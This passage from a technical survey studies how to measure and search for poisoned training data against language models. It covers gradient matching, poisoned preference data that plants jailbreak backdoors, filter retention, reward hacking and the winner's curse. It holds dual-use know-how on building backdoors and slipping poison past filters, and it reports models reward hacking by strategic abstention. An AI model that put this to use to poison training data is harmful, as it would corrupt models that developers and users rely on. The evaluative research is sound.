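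A model with two parameters shows why this matters. Let a be the strength of the wanted behaviour on held-out prompts. Let b affect the model's output only on the poison, so that raising b amounts to memorising the poison. The model's output on the poison is a + 0.75b, the poison's label is 1, and the clean data favours a = 0:

training loss = ½(1 − a − 0.75b)² + ½a²

Training starts from the clean model, where a and b are both 0. A step on the poison moves the parameters in the direction (1, 0.75), and the attacker wants (1, 0). The cosine is 0.8, which is good agreement. With a learning rate of 0.5, training then proceeds as follows:

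| Training steps | Wanted behaviour, a | Memorisation, b | Loss on the poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 0.0004 |

The first step produces a strong effect, but the clean data then pulls a back towards 0 while b keeps rising to fit the poison. By step 20 the model has learned the poison almost perfectly and the behaviour has nearly gone, so the loss on the poison is misleading here too. The poison's gradient keeps a cosine of 0.8 with the attacker's direction throughout, while the full training gradient's cosine drops from 0.8 to −0.86 after one step. If the clean data had no effect on a, the behaviour would settle at 0.64 instead of disappearing.

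*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) used a related signal for text, calculating L_adv after one simulated training step on a mixture of clean data and poison. In the two-parameter example, this would predict a strength of 0.5. The signal was averaged over several models that had stopped training at different times, but none had trained on the poison, so the average would also miss the memorisation.

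The effect of real poison doesn't have to fade like this. Wallace's group added 50 poison examples to a sentiment classifier's 67,439 training examples to make it label negative sentences about a certain film as positive. None of the 50 mentioned the film, yet newly trained models mislabelled 49% of the test sentences about it. With 50 examples that did name the film, the figure was 100%. Stopping training early weakened the attacks, which suggests that their effect was still growing. The results for a language model were weaker. After fine-tuning on about 50,000 comments plus 150 poison examples, it wrote something negative about a chosen product in nearly 20% of 100 samples.

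Geiping and colleagues also succeeded with networks trained from scratch, making one misclassify a chosen image by slightly altering 0.1% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their search uses one pretrained model and roughly as much computation as one pass through the training data. They estimate that an earlier attack, which differentiated through two training steps for each of 24 models, would need the equivalent of almost 9,000 passes.

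### Closeness to chosen bad parameters

Gradient Cancelling, the attack that Engstrom and colleagues used for comparison, looks for poison that would keep training at the parameters θ* of a bad model. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, do this by minimising

½‖g_D(θ*) + ε g_P(θ*)‖²

where g_D and g_P are the average gradients on the clean data and the poison, and ε is the number of poison examples per clean example. If the value is zero, a training run that arrived at θ* would stop there, but it may never arrive.

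Some parameters are out of reach for any poison within the budget. In logistic regression, the dot product of θ* with the gradient of a single example can't be lower than about −0.28, whatever the example contains. To cancel the gradient of the clean data, the attacker therefore needs

ε ≥ θ*·g_D(θ*) / 0.28

If the dot product on the clean data is 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poison example for every two clean ones. Lu and colleagues tested this threshold on a two-parameter model, using target parameters that got every test point wrong. Their poison lowered accuracy from 100% to 0%, but only when ε reached the threshold.

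For neural networks, their theory gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. For more than two classes, they also preferred a stricter threshold than the one they had proved, because it predicted their results better. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this threshold was 1.29, or more poison than clean data. Yet an ε of only 0.03 lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 21.7 for overwriting the network's parameters with the target parameters θ*. Gradient matching with the same ε lowered accuracy by 6.0 points. Poison can therefore do a lot of damage without getting the model to θ*.

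In that comparison, the poison could take values outside the range of real images. On MNIST, limiting the poison to the range of the clean data cut the damage to logistic regression from 22.8 points to 11.3. The far smaller drop that Engstrom and colleagues found with valid images is another reason to be cautious about the 13.7 points.

Rewarding poison for moving the parameters as far as possible from those of the clean model would be even worse. Lu and colleagues' 2022 attack changed the parameters of logistic regression by 2.45 times their original size but lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. A smaller change, equal to the parameters' original size and made by overwriting them directly, lowered accuracy by 70.9 points.

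### A gradient objective that carried through pretraining

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that gradient matching can predict a language model's final behaviour. It uses the technique for a benign purpose, to let the owner of a dataset find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response, both random token sequences, and keeps the full sequence out of the dataset. The owner then adds texts whose combined gradient, computed on one pretrained model, points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret sequence. A model trained on the dataset should rank the secret response highly when given the secret prompt.

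The researchers pretrained new models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, starting from different initial parameters, on 5 to 10 billion tokens. In the main experiments, the poison made up 0.003% of the tokens. They checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's most likely next tokens, for example the top 20. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that had not trained on the poison would pass the top-20 check by chance 0.04% of the time for each token.

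For the largest model and four secrets with five-token responses, the probability of doing this well by chance (the p-value) was 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵. A simpler poison, which placed pairs of tokens from the prompt and response in random text, gave a p-value of 1.55 × 10⁻³. Matching gradients was therefore much more effective than only pairing the right tokens. The poison still partly overlapped with the secret, since the sample that Bouaziz and colleagues print repeats short fragments from the end of the secret sequence.

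The tiny p-value shows that the effect was real but is a poor measure of its strength, since it would have been about 10⁻¹⁰ even if only four of the 20 response tokens had reached the top 20. Accuracy is a better measure. In tests with five-token responses, 100% of the tokens reached the top 20 in the largest model, 80% in the 360-million-parameter model and 20% in the smallest. Results also varied between experiments. In one with a single secret, the 360-million-parameter model reached only 25%. That figure stayed the same when the researchers doubled the dataset and halved the poison rate, and fell only to 20% when they did so again. As in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, the amount of poison seems to have mattered more than its share of the data.

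Scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the largest poisoned models scored between 68.2% and 70.5%, and the clean one scored 69.8%. MMLU could not have shown damage, however, because the clean model scored 24.5%, about what guessing achieves on four-option questions.

The behaviour also survived training on a further billion tokens of similar clean text, though the researchers did not test whether it would survive chat training. A quality classifier rated every poison text as low quality, so a developer who discarded low-quality texts would have removed all the poison.

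Bouaziz and colleagues used random tokens as the secret so that it would not interfere with the rest of the training data, which probably helped the attack succeed. This resembles the case in the two-parameter model where the clean data has no effect on a and the behaviour settles at 0.64. If an attacker wanted wrong answers about chemistry, the clean text would teach the right ones, so the success of *Winter Soldier* is weak evidence that gradient matching would work for that goal.

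### From a reward model to the final model

Some signals come from a model other than the target language model. For example, an attacker who poisons preference comparisons can test the reward model trained on them without running the reinforcement learning that would follow.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, showed early on how misleading this can be. They worked with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their poison reversed the preference between safer and more harmful responses when the prompt contained a trigger. They measured a reward model's accuracy as the share of test pairs in which it gave the safer response the higher score. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut this accuracy from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The final language models nevertheless stayed safe until the poison rate reached about 5%.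 For the 7-billion-parameter models, the results were:

| Poison rate | Reward model's accuracy with the trigger | Backdoor in the final model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

Between 4% and 5%, the reward model's accuracy barely changed, but the final model went from safe to compromised.

The fall from 75% to 44% sounds more dramatic than it is. An accuracy of 50% is coin-flipping, so at 44% the reward model favoured the harmful response in only 56% of pairs. Accuracy also ignores how much higher one response scores than the other, and reinforcement learning depends on that margin. The method that Rando and Tramèr used, PPO, maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If these were the only considerations and training found the optimum,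 the odds of a harmful response against a safe one would be

final odds = starting odds × exp(Δr/β)

where Δr is the extra reward for the harmful response. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and β is 0.5. A margin of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7, so harmful responses remain rare. A margin of 4 multiplies them by almost 3,000, to about 3 to 1. The reward model ranks the pair in the same wrong order in both cases, so its accuracy is identical. Rando and Tramèr did find that these wrong margins grew with the poison rate.

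The language model must also generate a harmful response before training can reward it. A higher poison rate puts the trigger in more prompts, which gives the model more chances to generate harmful responses that are rewarded.

Rando and Tramèr ran an experiment that separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the reward model. At a poison rate of 3%, one pass of reinforcement learning produced no backdoor, but two passes did. The outcome therefore depended partly on the amount of reinforcement learning, and the 5% figure is specific to their training recipe. That figure doesn't reflect the reward model alone either, because the supervised fine-tuning data was also poisoned. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that small amounts of poison had so little effect because human annotators often disagree, so training on preferences already has to tolerate wrong labels.

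*Best-of-Venom* (2024) poisoned reward models to favour positive or negative mentions of a chosen entity, then counted those mentions in the language model's responses over successive stages of training. It also tested the reward models on pairs of responses similar to those they would compare in use. Results on these pairs should be a better proxy for the attack's success than results on pairs that merely resemble the poisoned data.

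DPO has no separate reward model and may be easier to poison. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier research in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant harmful backdoors through DPO. Sanderson and colleagues also found that poisoned preference data alone worked well with DPO in their smallest model and had little effect with PPO. But the DPO experiment by Wu and colleagues showed that a learned preference may not become behaviour even without a reward model.

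### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Main computation | Access required | What could still prevent the damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on the poison | Training on the poison, then one evaluation | A poisoned model's probabilities | The model memorises the poison without generalising |
| Feature similarity | Repeated evaluation of one existing model | Its internal features | Training changes the features |
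| Gradient matching | Gradients at one trained model | Its parameters and examples of the wanted behaviour | Clean data reverses the effect in later steps |
| One-step look-ahead | Gradients through one simulated step, often for several models | The same, plus a sample of clean data | The same |
| Target parameters | Gradients at the target | The target, the loss function and the clean data | Training never reaches the target |
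| Reward-model accuracy | Training a reward model | Preference data and the reward model's scores | Reinforcement learning doesn't pass the preference on |

More computation does not necessarily make a signal more reliable. Reward-model accuracy requires training a whole model, yet it did not distinguish a poison rate of 4% from one of 5%. Gradient matching in *Winter Soldier* used a single pretrained model and predicted behaviour after billions of tokens of new training. How strongly the clean data opposes the behaviour the attacker wants may matter more than the choice of signal. Of these searches, only the look-ahead and target-parameter methods take the clean data's gradient into account.

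## How an attack reward is satisfied without the intended damage

A search for poisoned training data optimizes a score its designers chose, but that score can rise without the damage they intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. Proxy signals are the more obviously vulnerable objective, but measured damage is vulnerable too, because a victim model can do badly on a test for reasons that have little to do with what it knows.

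### Three candidates and one filter

Suppose an evaluator has three sets of poisoned training data, and the developer's filter keeps or discards each set as a whole. A discarded set does no damage.

| Poison | Chance that the filter keeps it | Damage if kept | Expected damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99% | 0 points | 0 points |
| B | 60% | 2 points | 1.2 points |
| C | 10% | 8 points | 0.8 points |

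Expected damage is the product of the two middle columns. A search that maximises data retention picks A, one that trains on unfiltered poison and maximises the damage picks C, and only one that maximises expected damage picks B.

An evaluator who wants to know what would happen if the filter failed should choose C instead of B. So should one who can tolerate any loss below 5 points, because only C ever exceeds 5 points.

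The product is correct here because the filter keeps either all of the poison or none of it. Real filters usually keep some examples and remove others, and then the product is correct only if damage is proportional to the amount of poison that remains. Suppose 100 poisoned examples do 8 points of damage if at least 50 survive the filter, and none otherwise. If the filter keeps each example independently with 40% probability, the chance that at least 50 survive is about 3%. The expected damage is then about 0.2 points, but the product gives 3.2. If the filter keeps each example with 60% probability, the chance is about 98% and the expected damage is about 7.9 points, but the product gives 4.8.

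Real poison can behave like this. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made models classify negative text as positive whenever it mentioned a chosen name. With only correctly labelled poison, they needed at least 100 examples for an effective attack. The poisoned model misclassified 55.6% of the test texts with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. Losing half of the 400 at random would therefore reduce the rate by only about 6 points, whereas multiplying 77.6% by the surviving half would predict a fall to 38.8%.

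Filters don't remove poison at random, either. In another test by Wan and colleagues, 100 incorrectly labelled examples produced a misclassification rate of 92.8% without filtering. Discarding the 6.3% of the training data with the highest loss removed half of the poison, and retraining on the rest lowered the rate to 35.2%. The rate may have fallen by more than half because the model had learned most from the examples with the highest loss.

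The reliable solution is to make the filter part of A, the training procedure in the two-level problem. The evaluator filters the poisoned dataset, trains on what is left and measures the damage. This needs no product or assumption about thresholds, but it needs a training run for every candidate.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition. They were writing about policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions, but the definition applies equally well to sets of poison. Let R be the reward and V the quantity that the designer really wants to maximise. The pair is hackable if there are two options, x and y, such that

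R(x) < R(y) and V(x) > V(y)

In the example, let V be expected damage. Retention is hackable because it ranks A above B, and damage if kept is hackable because it ranks C above B.

The definition allows ties. A crude test that scores B and C as 1 and A as 0 is unhackable because it never reverses a pair, but it can't be used to choose between B and C. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that aren't all equivalent, there is a proxy of this kind that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking.

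This guarantee disappears when the search trains a generator that randomly varies the poison it writes, because the generator can mix its options in any proportion. Suppose one generator produces A half the time and C half the time. Its average score on the crude test is 0.5 and its expected damage is 0.4 points. A second generator produces B 40% of the time and A 60% of the time. Its average score is 0.4 and its expected damage is 0.48 points, so the crude test ranks the less harmful generator higher. Skalse and colleagues show that if every mixture is available, a reward that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks all the mixtures exactly as V does.

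No easily computed proxy will meet that standard, but a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments with deliberately flawed rewards, where hacking occurred in five of nine settings. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts reversals that no search would find.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition that is easier to use. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true objective across the behaviour of some base policy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true objective than that base policy.

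If the base is a random choice among A, B and C, its average expected damage is 0.67 points. Retention has a correlation of −0.60 with expected damage across the three sets, so it isn't a proxy under this definition, and choosing A is the result of a bad objective. Damage if kept has a correlation of 0.42 and leads to C, whose expected damage of 0.8 points is above the base, so choosing C isn't hacking, even though the search missed B. An evaluator can apply this standard by checking whether the winner of a search does more damage than randomly chosen candidates.

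A reward can be hacked even when it correlates strongly with the intended objective. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a model with three possible outputs, whose acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model initially produces the worst one only 2% of the time. A flawed reward scores the outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. When outputs are weighted by how often the model initially produces them, the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88. A search for the highest reward would still find the worst output, which has almost no weight in the correlation because it is initially rare.

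### Over-optimisation

The longer a search continues, the more likely it is to reach such rare cases. Over-optimisation happens when the reward keeps rising while the result the designer wanted stops improving or gets worse. In 2023, Gao and colleagues studied this by training language models against one reward model and scoring them with another, which stood in for human judgement. They used the KL divergence, K, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same responses, to measure how far the trained model had moved from its starting point. The second reward model's score at first rose in proportion to √K, and later fell.

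Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the gain also depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data helps only slowly, since going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by just 22%. The formula closely fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter model, rather than people, labelled all the comparisons. By analogy, an evaluator who trains a low-compute predictor of damage on a few dozen measured runs shouldn't expect it to guide a very long search.

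In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a legal reasoning model's proxy reward while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 changed from wrong to right. The decline started early in the 476-step run. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. The finished model's responses were on average 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

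Updating the reward model during training may not be enough to prevent this. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on a stronger expert model's numerical scores. The researchers updated it repeatedly, but over-optimisation returned within 200 steps each time. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

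Besides rising and then falling, true performance can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours, according to research cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). Wahi also points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks candidates correctly even though its values are wrong, so choosing the candidate with the highest score does no harm.

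None of these studies involved poison, but a generator trained to write poison is also trained against a reward, so it carries the same risk. Choosing from a pool of finished candidates carries it too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, DPO and selection among finished outputs.

The usual precaution is a penalty like the one in PPO. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a proxy, penalties prevented a collapse in true reward but allowed only a small improvement. The true reward was 16.37 before this training, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty, and 16.94 with the best version of a penalty that punishes unusual outputs more severely. The equivalent in a poison search would be to penalise candidates that differ greatly from those on which the evaluator has checked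 the proxy against measured damage.

### Lower scores with the knowledge intact

Measured damage is harder to hack than retention because it comes from a trained model's performance. But it is still a score that a program or grader computes from the model's output. If the scorer looks for a letter from A to D and the victim writes out the correct answer in words, the victim gets no credit. Refusals and answers cut off by a length limit have the same effect.

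For a scorer that gives no credit to answers it can't read,

accuracy = share of answers it can read × accuracy on those answers

Suppose the scorer can read 98% of the clean model's answers and 80% of the victim's, and each model gets 61.2% of its readable answers right. The clean model's accuracy is 60% and the victim's is 49%. The measured damage is 11 points, but there is no sign that the victim knows any less. (The readable questions could be easier for one model than for the other, so equal accuracy on them isn't proof.)

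Refusals are harder to interpret because whether they are harmful depends on the attacker's goal. A model that declines half of all science questions is much less useful, which is enough for an attacker who wants to disrupt a service but not for one who wants people to believe false answers. The title of *Better Call Reward* describes its model's hack as strategic abstention. If the scorer counted abstentions as errors, some of the 43-point fall may not reflect lost legal knowledge.

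A grader's preferences can also distort the score. Wahi reports that a prompt change that adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but did not change the system's precision at its real task, identifying defects. Conversely, in a poisoning experiment, poison that only taught a model to avoid a judge's preferred vocabulary could make its answers appear worse.

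In a separate experiment, Wan and colleagues measured a large drop in scores that doesn't indicate lost knowledge. They tried to make models fail at any task when the input contained a trigger phrase. Their more effective poisoned examples paired such inputs with the trigger phrase as the output. They poisoned up to 72 of the 756 training tasks and tested the models on 119 held-out tasks, scoring most responses by how closely they matched a reference answer.

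With this poison, adding the trigger to the test inputs lowered scores by an average of 39.3 points across Wan and colleagues' settings. Adding the trigger also lowered the clean model's score, by 8.1 points in one comparison. They had expected some drop in the clean model's score, because inserting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong. The poison therefore can't account for all of the 39.3 points.

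When the trigger was present, the poisoned model often output a single character or nothing at all. Its outputs averaged 2.0 characters, compared with 27.3 for the clean model. Its training data had taught it to repeat the trigger phrase, but it usually didn't. Without the trigger, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the clean one 46.2. The poisoned model could evidently still do the tasks, but the trigger stopped it from answering.

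This was a success for Wan and colleagues, whose attacker wanted the model to become useless on inputs that mention a particular person or product. The drop in score would be misleading evidence that the poison had erased knowledge or made the model give believable wrong answers. A search that rewards only a lower score may well favour this kind of poison, because a two-character output matches almost no reference, while a believable wrong answer usually shares some words with the right one.

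### How to tell lost knowledge from a failure to answer

Four tests can help explain why a score fell. The matched clean model needs the same tests, because a change of format or further training could affect any model.

The easiest way to check whether a poisoned model has lost knowledge is to test it in a second answer format. If it scores 11 points below the clean model on open questions but only 1 point below on multiple-choice questions, most of the damage is probably in how it answers. If it scores about 11 points lower on both, lost knowledge is more likely, although the poison could have disrupted how it answers in both formats.

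The likelihood of the correct answer can be calculated without generating any text, but its absolute value can be misleading. Suppose the clean model gives the right option a probability of 0.60, the wrong options 0.30 in total, and other text the remaining 0.10. The victim gives the right option 0.06, the wrong options 0.03 in total, and a refusal the remaining 0.91. The loss on the right answer rises from 0.51 to 2.81, which looks like severe damage. But the right option has two thirds of the total probability given to the options in both models, so the victim's relative preference for it hasn't changed. A search that uses loss on correct answers as its reward can therefore also be hacked by refusals.

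People who read the answers catch problems that nobody thought to test for. A reader who doesn't know which model wrote which answer can sort a random sample into wrong answers, refusals, unfinished answers, unreadable answers and right answers that the grader marked wrong. Reading even 50 answers would have revealed the two-character outputs in the experiment by Wan and colleagues.

Briefly retraining the victim model on clean data can show whether it still has the knowledge being tested. The data should teach the model to answer properly without containing any of the tested facts. Before a chemistry test, for example, it could consist of history questions in the same format. If the chemistry score recovers, the model must have retained the chemistry. A score that stays low is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the retraining may have been too short.

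The typical results would be:

| Cause of the lower score | Second format | Right option's share of probability | Human reading | Brief clean retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreadable format | Score recovers | Unchanged | Right answers that the scorer missed | Score recovers |
| Refusals | Score may stay low | Unchanged | Refusals | Score recovers |
| Truncated output | Score recovers if answers are short | Unchanged | Unfinished answers | Score recovers |
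| Misled grader | Score recovers if an answer key replaces the grader | Unchanged | Right answers marked wrong | Score may stay low |
| Lost knowledge | Score stays low | Lower | Wrong answers | Score stays low |

Real poison may have several of these effects at once. An attack can still do harm if the score recovers after retraining, since people may use the model before anyone retrains it. In the trigger experiment, the scores without the trigger are enough to answer most of the question, because they show that the model could still do the tasks.

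### Constraints and combined rewards

If candidates must pass a retention test before the evaluator ranks them by damage, the result depends on the pass mark. In the example with three sets of poison, requiring a 50% chance of being kept selects B, requiring 5% selects C, and requiring 70% leaves only A, which is harmless. Laidlaw and colleagues criticize constraints in general for merely shifting the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints. That is fair, but a retention constraint can at least be based on evidence, such as the smallest number of documents that has ever worked for that kind of attack.

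Adding the two quantities together is worse than it looks. Let the reward be the chance of being kept plus λ times the damage if kept:

- A scores 0.99
- B scores 0.60 + 2λ
- C scores 0.10 + 8λ

The weighted sum selects A if the weight λ is below about 0.11 and C if it is above. It never selects B, although B has the highest expected damage. B is a compromise between A and C, and a weighted sum can favour the extremes over a compromise. Multiplying the two quantities selects B, but this works only under the all-or-nothing filter.

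Adding terms to the reward can also make training unstable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write prompts that cause other models to misbehave. When they added a reward for variety, some runs produced more varied and more successful attacks, but others collapsed and produced very poor ones.

RankPoison, an attack on preference data, shows how much one aim can cost another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, wanted to make a 7-billion-parameter model give longer responses, which cost more to generate, without making it less safe. They reversed 5% of the preference labels, choosing pairs in which the rejected response was much longer. A quality filter, which here belongs to the attacker, first excluded reversals that seemed likely to interfere with safety training. The results after reinforcement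 learning were:

| Labels reversed | Average response length in tokens | Responses longer than the clean model's | Harmful responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean model) | 63.1 | – | 7.41% |
| Random choice of suitable pairs | 73.5 | 57.09% | 13.65% |
| RankPoison with quality filter | 85.6 | 73.10% | 9.90% |
| RankPoison without quality filter | 116.1 | 82.41% | 16.67% |

The filter reduced the increase in harmful responses from 9.3 points to 2.5, but it also made the attack less effective at lengthening responses. The share of responses that were longer than the clean model's fell only from 82% to 73%, but the average increase in length fell by more than half, from 53 tokens to 22.5. Neither version is better in general, since an attacker who wants to run up costs and doesn't mind being noticed would leave the filter out.

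### Several graders

Using more than one grader makes the reward harder to hack if the graders make different mistakes. Suppose each of two graders wrongly approves 10% of harmless candidates. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmless candidates will get past both, but if they make the same errors, the figure is still 10%.

RankPoison's quality filter relied on a reward model trained on clean data. A clean reward model scored the poisoned model's responses slightly higher on average than the clean model's (2.69 compared with 2.54), but a separate moderation model flagged more of them as harmful (9.90% compared with 7.41%). An evaluation that used only the clean reward model would have missed the attack's effect on safety.

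Wang and colleagues also tried using the moderation model in the filter. The poisoned model's responses became longer, at 90.8 tokens, and the share of harmful ones fell to 8.31%. This looks like an improvement on both aims, but the moderation model was now used to help select the poison as well as to grade the result. Because the clean reward model was no longer used for selection, its average score of 2.76 offers some independent support for the improvement.

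Padmakumar and colleagues report less reward hacking with varied graders, although they studied attacks on models in use, not on training data. In early experiments, they trained on one goal at a time and based the reward on a single automatic detector that searched responses for particular patterns. The model typically learned simpler attacks and hacked the reward more. They then trained on many goals at once, with a language model judging success by a separate rubric for each goal, and found no significant examples of reward hacking.

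They suggest that the varied judgements and more detailed instructions prevented it. This is plausible, but the observation is qualitative, and the number of goals changed along with the grader. A controlled test would keep the goals and instructions the same and change only the source of the reward.

Their success rates also show the value of a grader not used in training. On training goals, graded with the same kind of rubrics as the reward, the best model's success rate rose from 34% before training to 85%. On new goals, graded by detectors not used in its training, the rate rose from 21% to 29%. The unfamiliar goals probably explain some of this difference, but the smaller improvement is the more convincing evidence that the model had become better at finding attacks.

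### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether searching for poison with a retention reward or a damage reward leads to more harmful language models. A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found none, though it could easily have missed one. The closest was *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which studies how to select sets of poison for stronger backdoors. It considers scores for individual examples and models that predict the result of training on a whole set, but both are meant to estimate the attack's effect, not its retention. Fendley and colleagues' review of the field recorded persistence, detectability, attack success and ordinary task performance separately for each attack, so readers can compare published attacks but not rewards for the same search.

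A fair test would give both searches the same total computation, not the same number of candidates. A retention search could examine thousands of candidates in the time a damage search takes to train one model, then use most of its computation to train on the candidates that passed the filters. Whether that would make up for its poorer reward probably depends on how rare damaging poison is among the text that passes.

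## Overfitting to the reward questions and to the surrogate model

A search for poisoned training data can overfit to the questions used to compute its reward. Suppose the attacker wants a model to get science questions wrong, and the reward is the damage measured on 500 science questions with a reliable answer key. The highest-scoring poison may make the model wrong about those 500 questions and hardly any others. This differs from reward hacking because the reward measures the right thing, but on too small a sample. Using 5,000 questions would reduce overfitting, but it wouldn't fix a scorer that can't parse the victim's answers.

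Poison can also overfit to the surrogate model, so an evaluator who tries it out on a single surrogate may end up with poison that harms only that model.

### The best of many noisy scores

Even choosing the candidate with the highest of many noisy scores can cause overfitting, because that candidate may have come top partly or wholly by luck, not because it is the most harmful. Smith and Winkler described this effect, the optimizer's curse, in 2006.

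Suppose an evaluator scores 200 candidates, none of which does any damage, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. That is a realistic figure for one training run and 500 questions, since the 1.4 points from the choice of questions and 1.5 points from the random seed in the earlier example combine to about 2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 200 is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore appears to do

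2 × 2.75 ≈ 5.5 points

of damage. A result 2.75 standard errors from zero would be convincing if the evaluator had tested only one candidate, but here it is what harmless text produces on average.

Now suppose the candidates really do differ, and their true effects vary normally around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard deviation of the scores is then √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, so the winner's average score is 2.24 × 2.75 ≈ 6.1 points. The reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the formula for the winner's expected true effect, measured from the average candidate:

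reliability × standard deviation of the scores × expected maximum = 0.2 × 2.24 × 2.75 ≈ 1.2 points

The other 4.9 points are luck. The same formula shows how an evaluator could improve the result, if halving the noise takes four training runs per candidate and four times as many questions:

| Candidates | Noise in each score | Training runs | Winner's score | Winner's true damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
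| 200 | 2 points | 200 | 6.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 10,000 | 8.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 1 point | 200 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 200 | 1 point | 800 | 3.9 points | 1.9 points |

With 200 training runs, testing 50 candidates four times each is better than testing 200 candidates once each. The selected poison would have a much lower score but do more damage.

These figures depend on assuming a normal distribution. If most candidates do nothing and a few are very harmful, a high score is more likely to be real than the formula implies. *Pick Your Poison* found large real differences of this kind with an 8-billion-parameter model. In one small-scale experiment, randomly chosen sets of poison had an average attack success rate of 4%. The best of 1,500 sets, chosen by its loss on validation prompts, reached 39% on separate test prompts. If the noise has more extreme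 values than a normal distribution would produce, for example because a training run occasionally goes badly wrong, a high score is less likely to be real than the formula implies.

Assuming independent errors usually exaggerates the problem. When every candidate answers the same questions, some of the error is common to all of them and can't affect which one wins. If half the noise variance is common, the best of 200 harmless candidates appears to do 3.9 points of damage on average instead of 5.5. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) compares sharing the questions with dividing them among the candidates, using eight configurations of a language model. Dividing them has another disadvantage, because each candidate answers only an eighth of the questions. Even with shared questions, the common error remains in the winner's reported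 damage.

A search that improves one set of poison step by step can be misled at every step. Suppose a proposed change would reduce the true damage by 2 points, the noise is again 2 points, and the search accepts any change that appears to increase the damage. It will accept this one 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse* calculates that, when it does, the change's score is too high by an average of 1.53 times the noise, or about 3 points. The search would therefore record a gain of about 1 point for a change that made the poison 2 points weaker.

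### Three sets of questions

The usual precaution is to divide the questions into three sets:

- Reward questions determine the score of every candidate during the search.
- Selection questions determine which of the finalists to keep, when to stop the search and which settings to use.
- Final questions measure the damage done by the chosen poison, once.

The scores on the selection questions are also too high, but by less. If ten finalists are all harmless and the noise is 2 points, the top scorer still appears to do about 3.1 points of damage. Only the final questions give an estimate that the choice of winner hasn't inflated.

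The final measurement needs new training runs as well as new questions. In the example with 200 candidates of varying harm, suppose that half the noise variance comes from the choice of questions and half from the training seed. The winner's 6.1 points then consist, on average, of 1.2 points of general damage, 2.5 specific to those questions and 2.5 specific to that training run. Testing the same victim on new questions would give about 3.7 points, as would testing newly trained victims on the old questions. Testing newly trained victims on new questions would give about 1.2 points.

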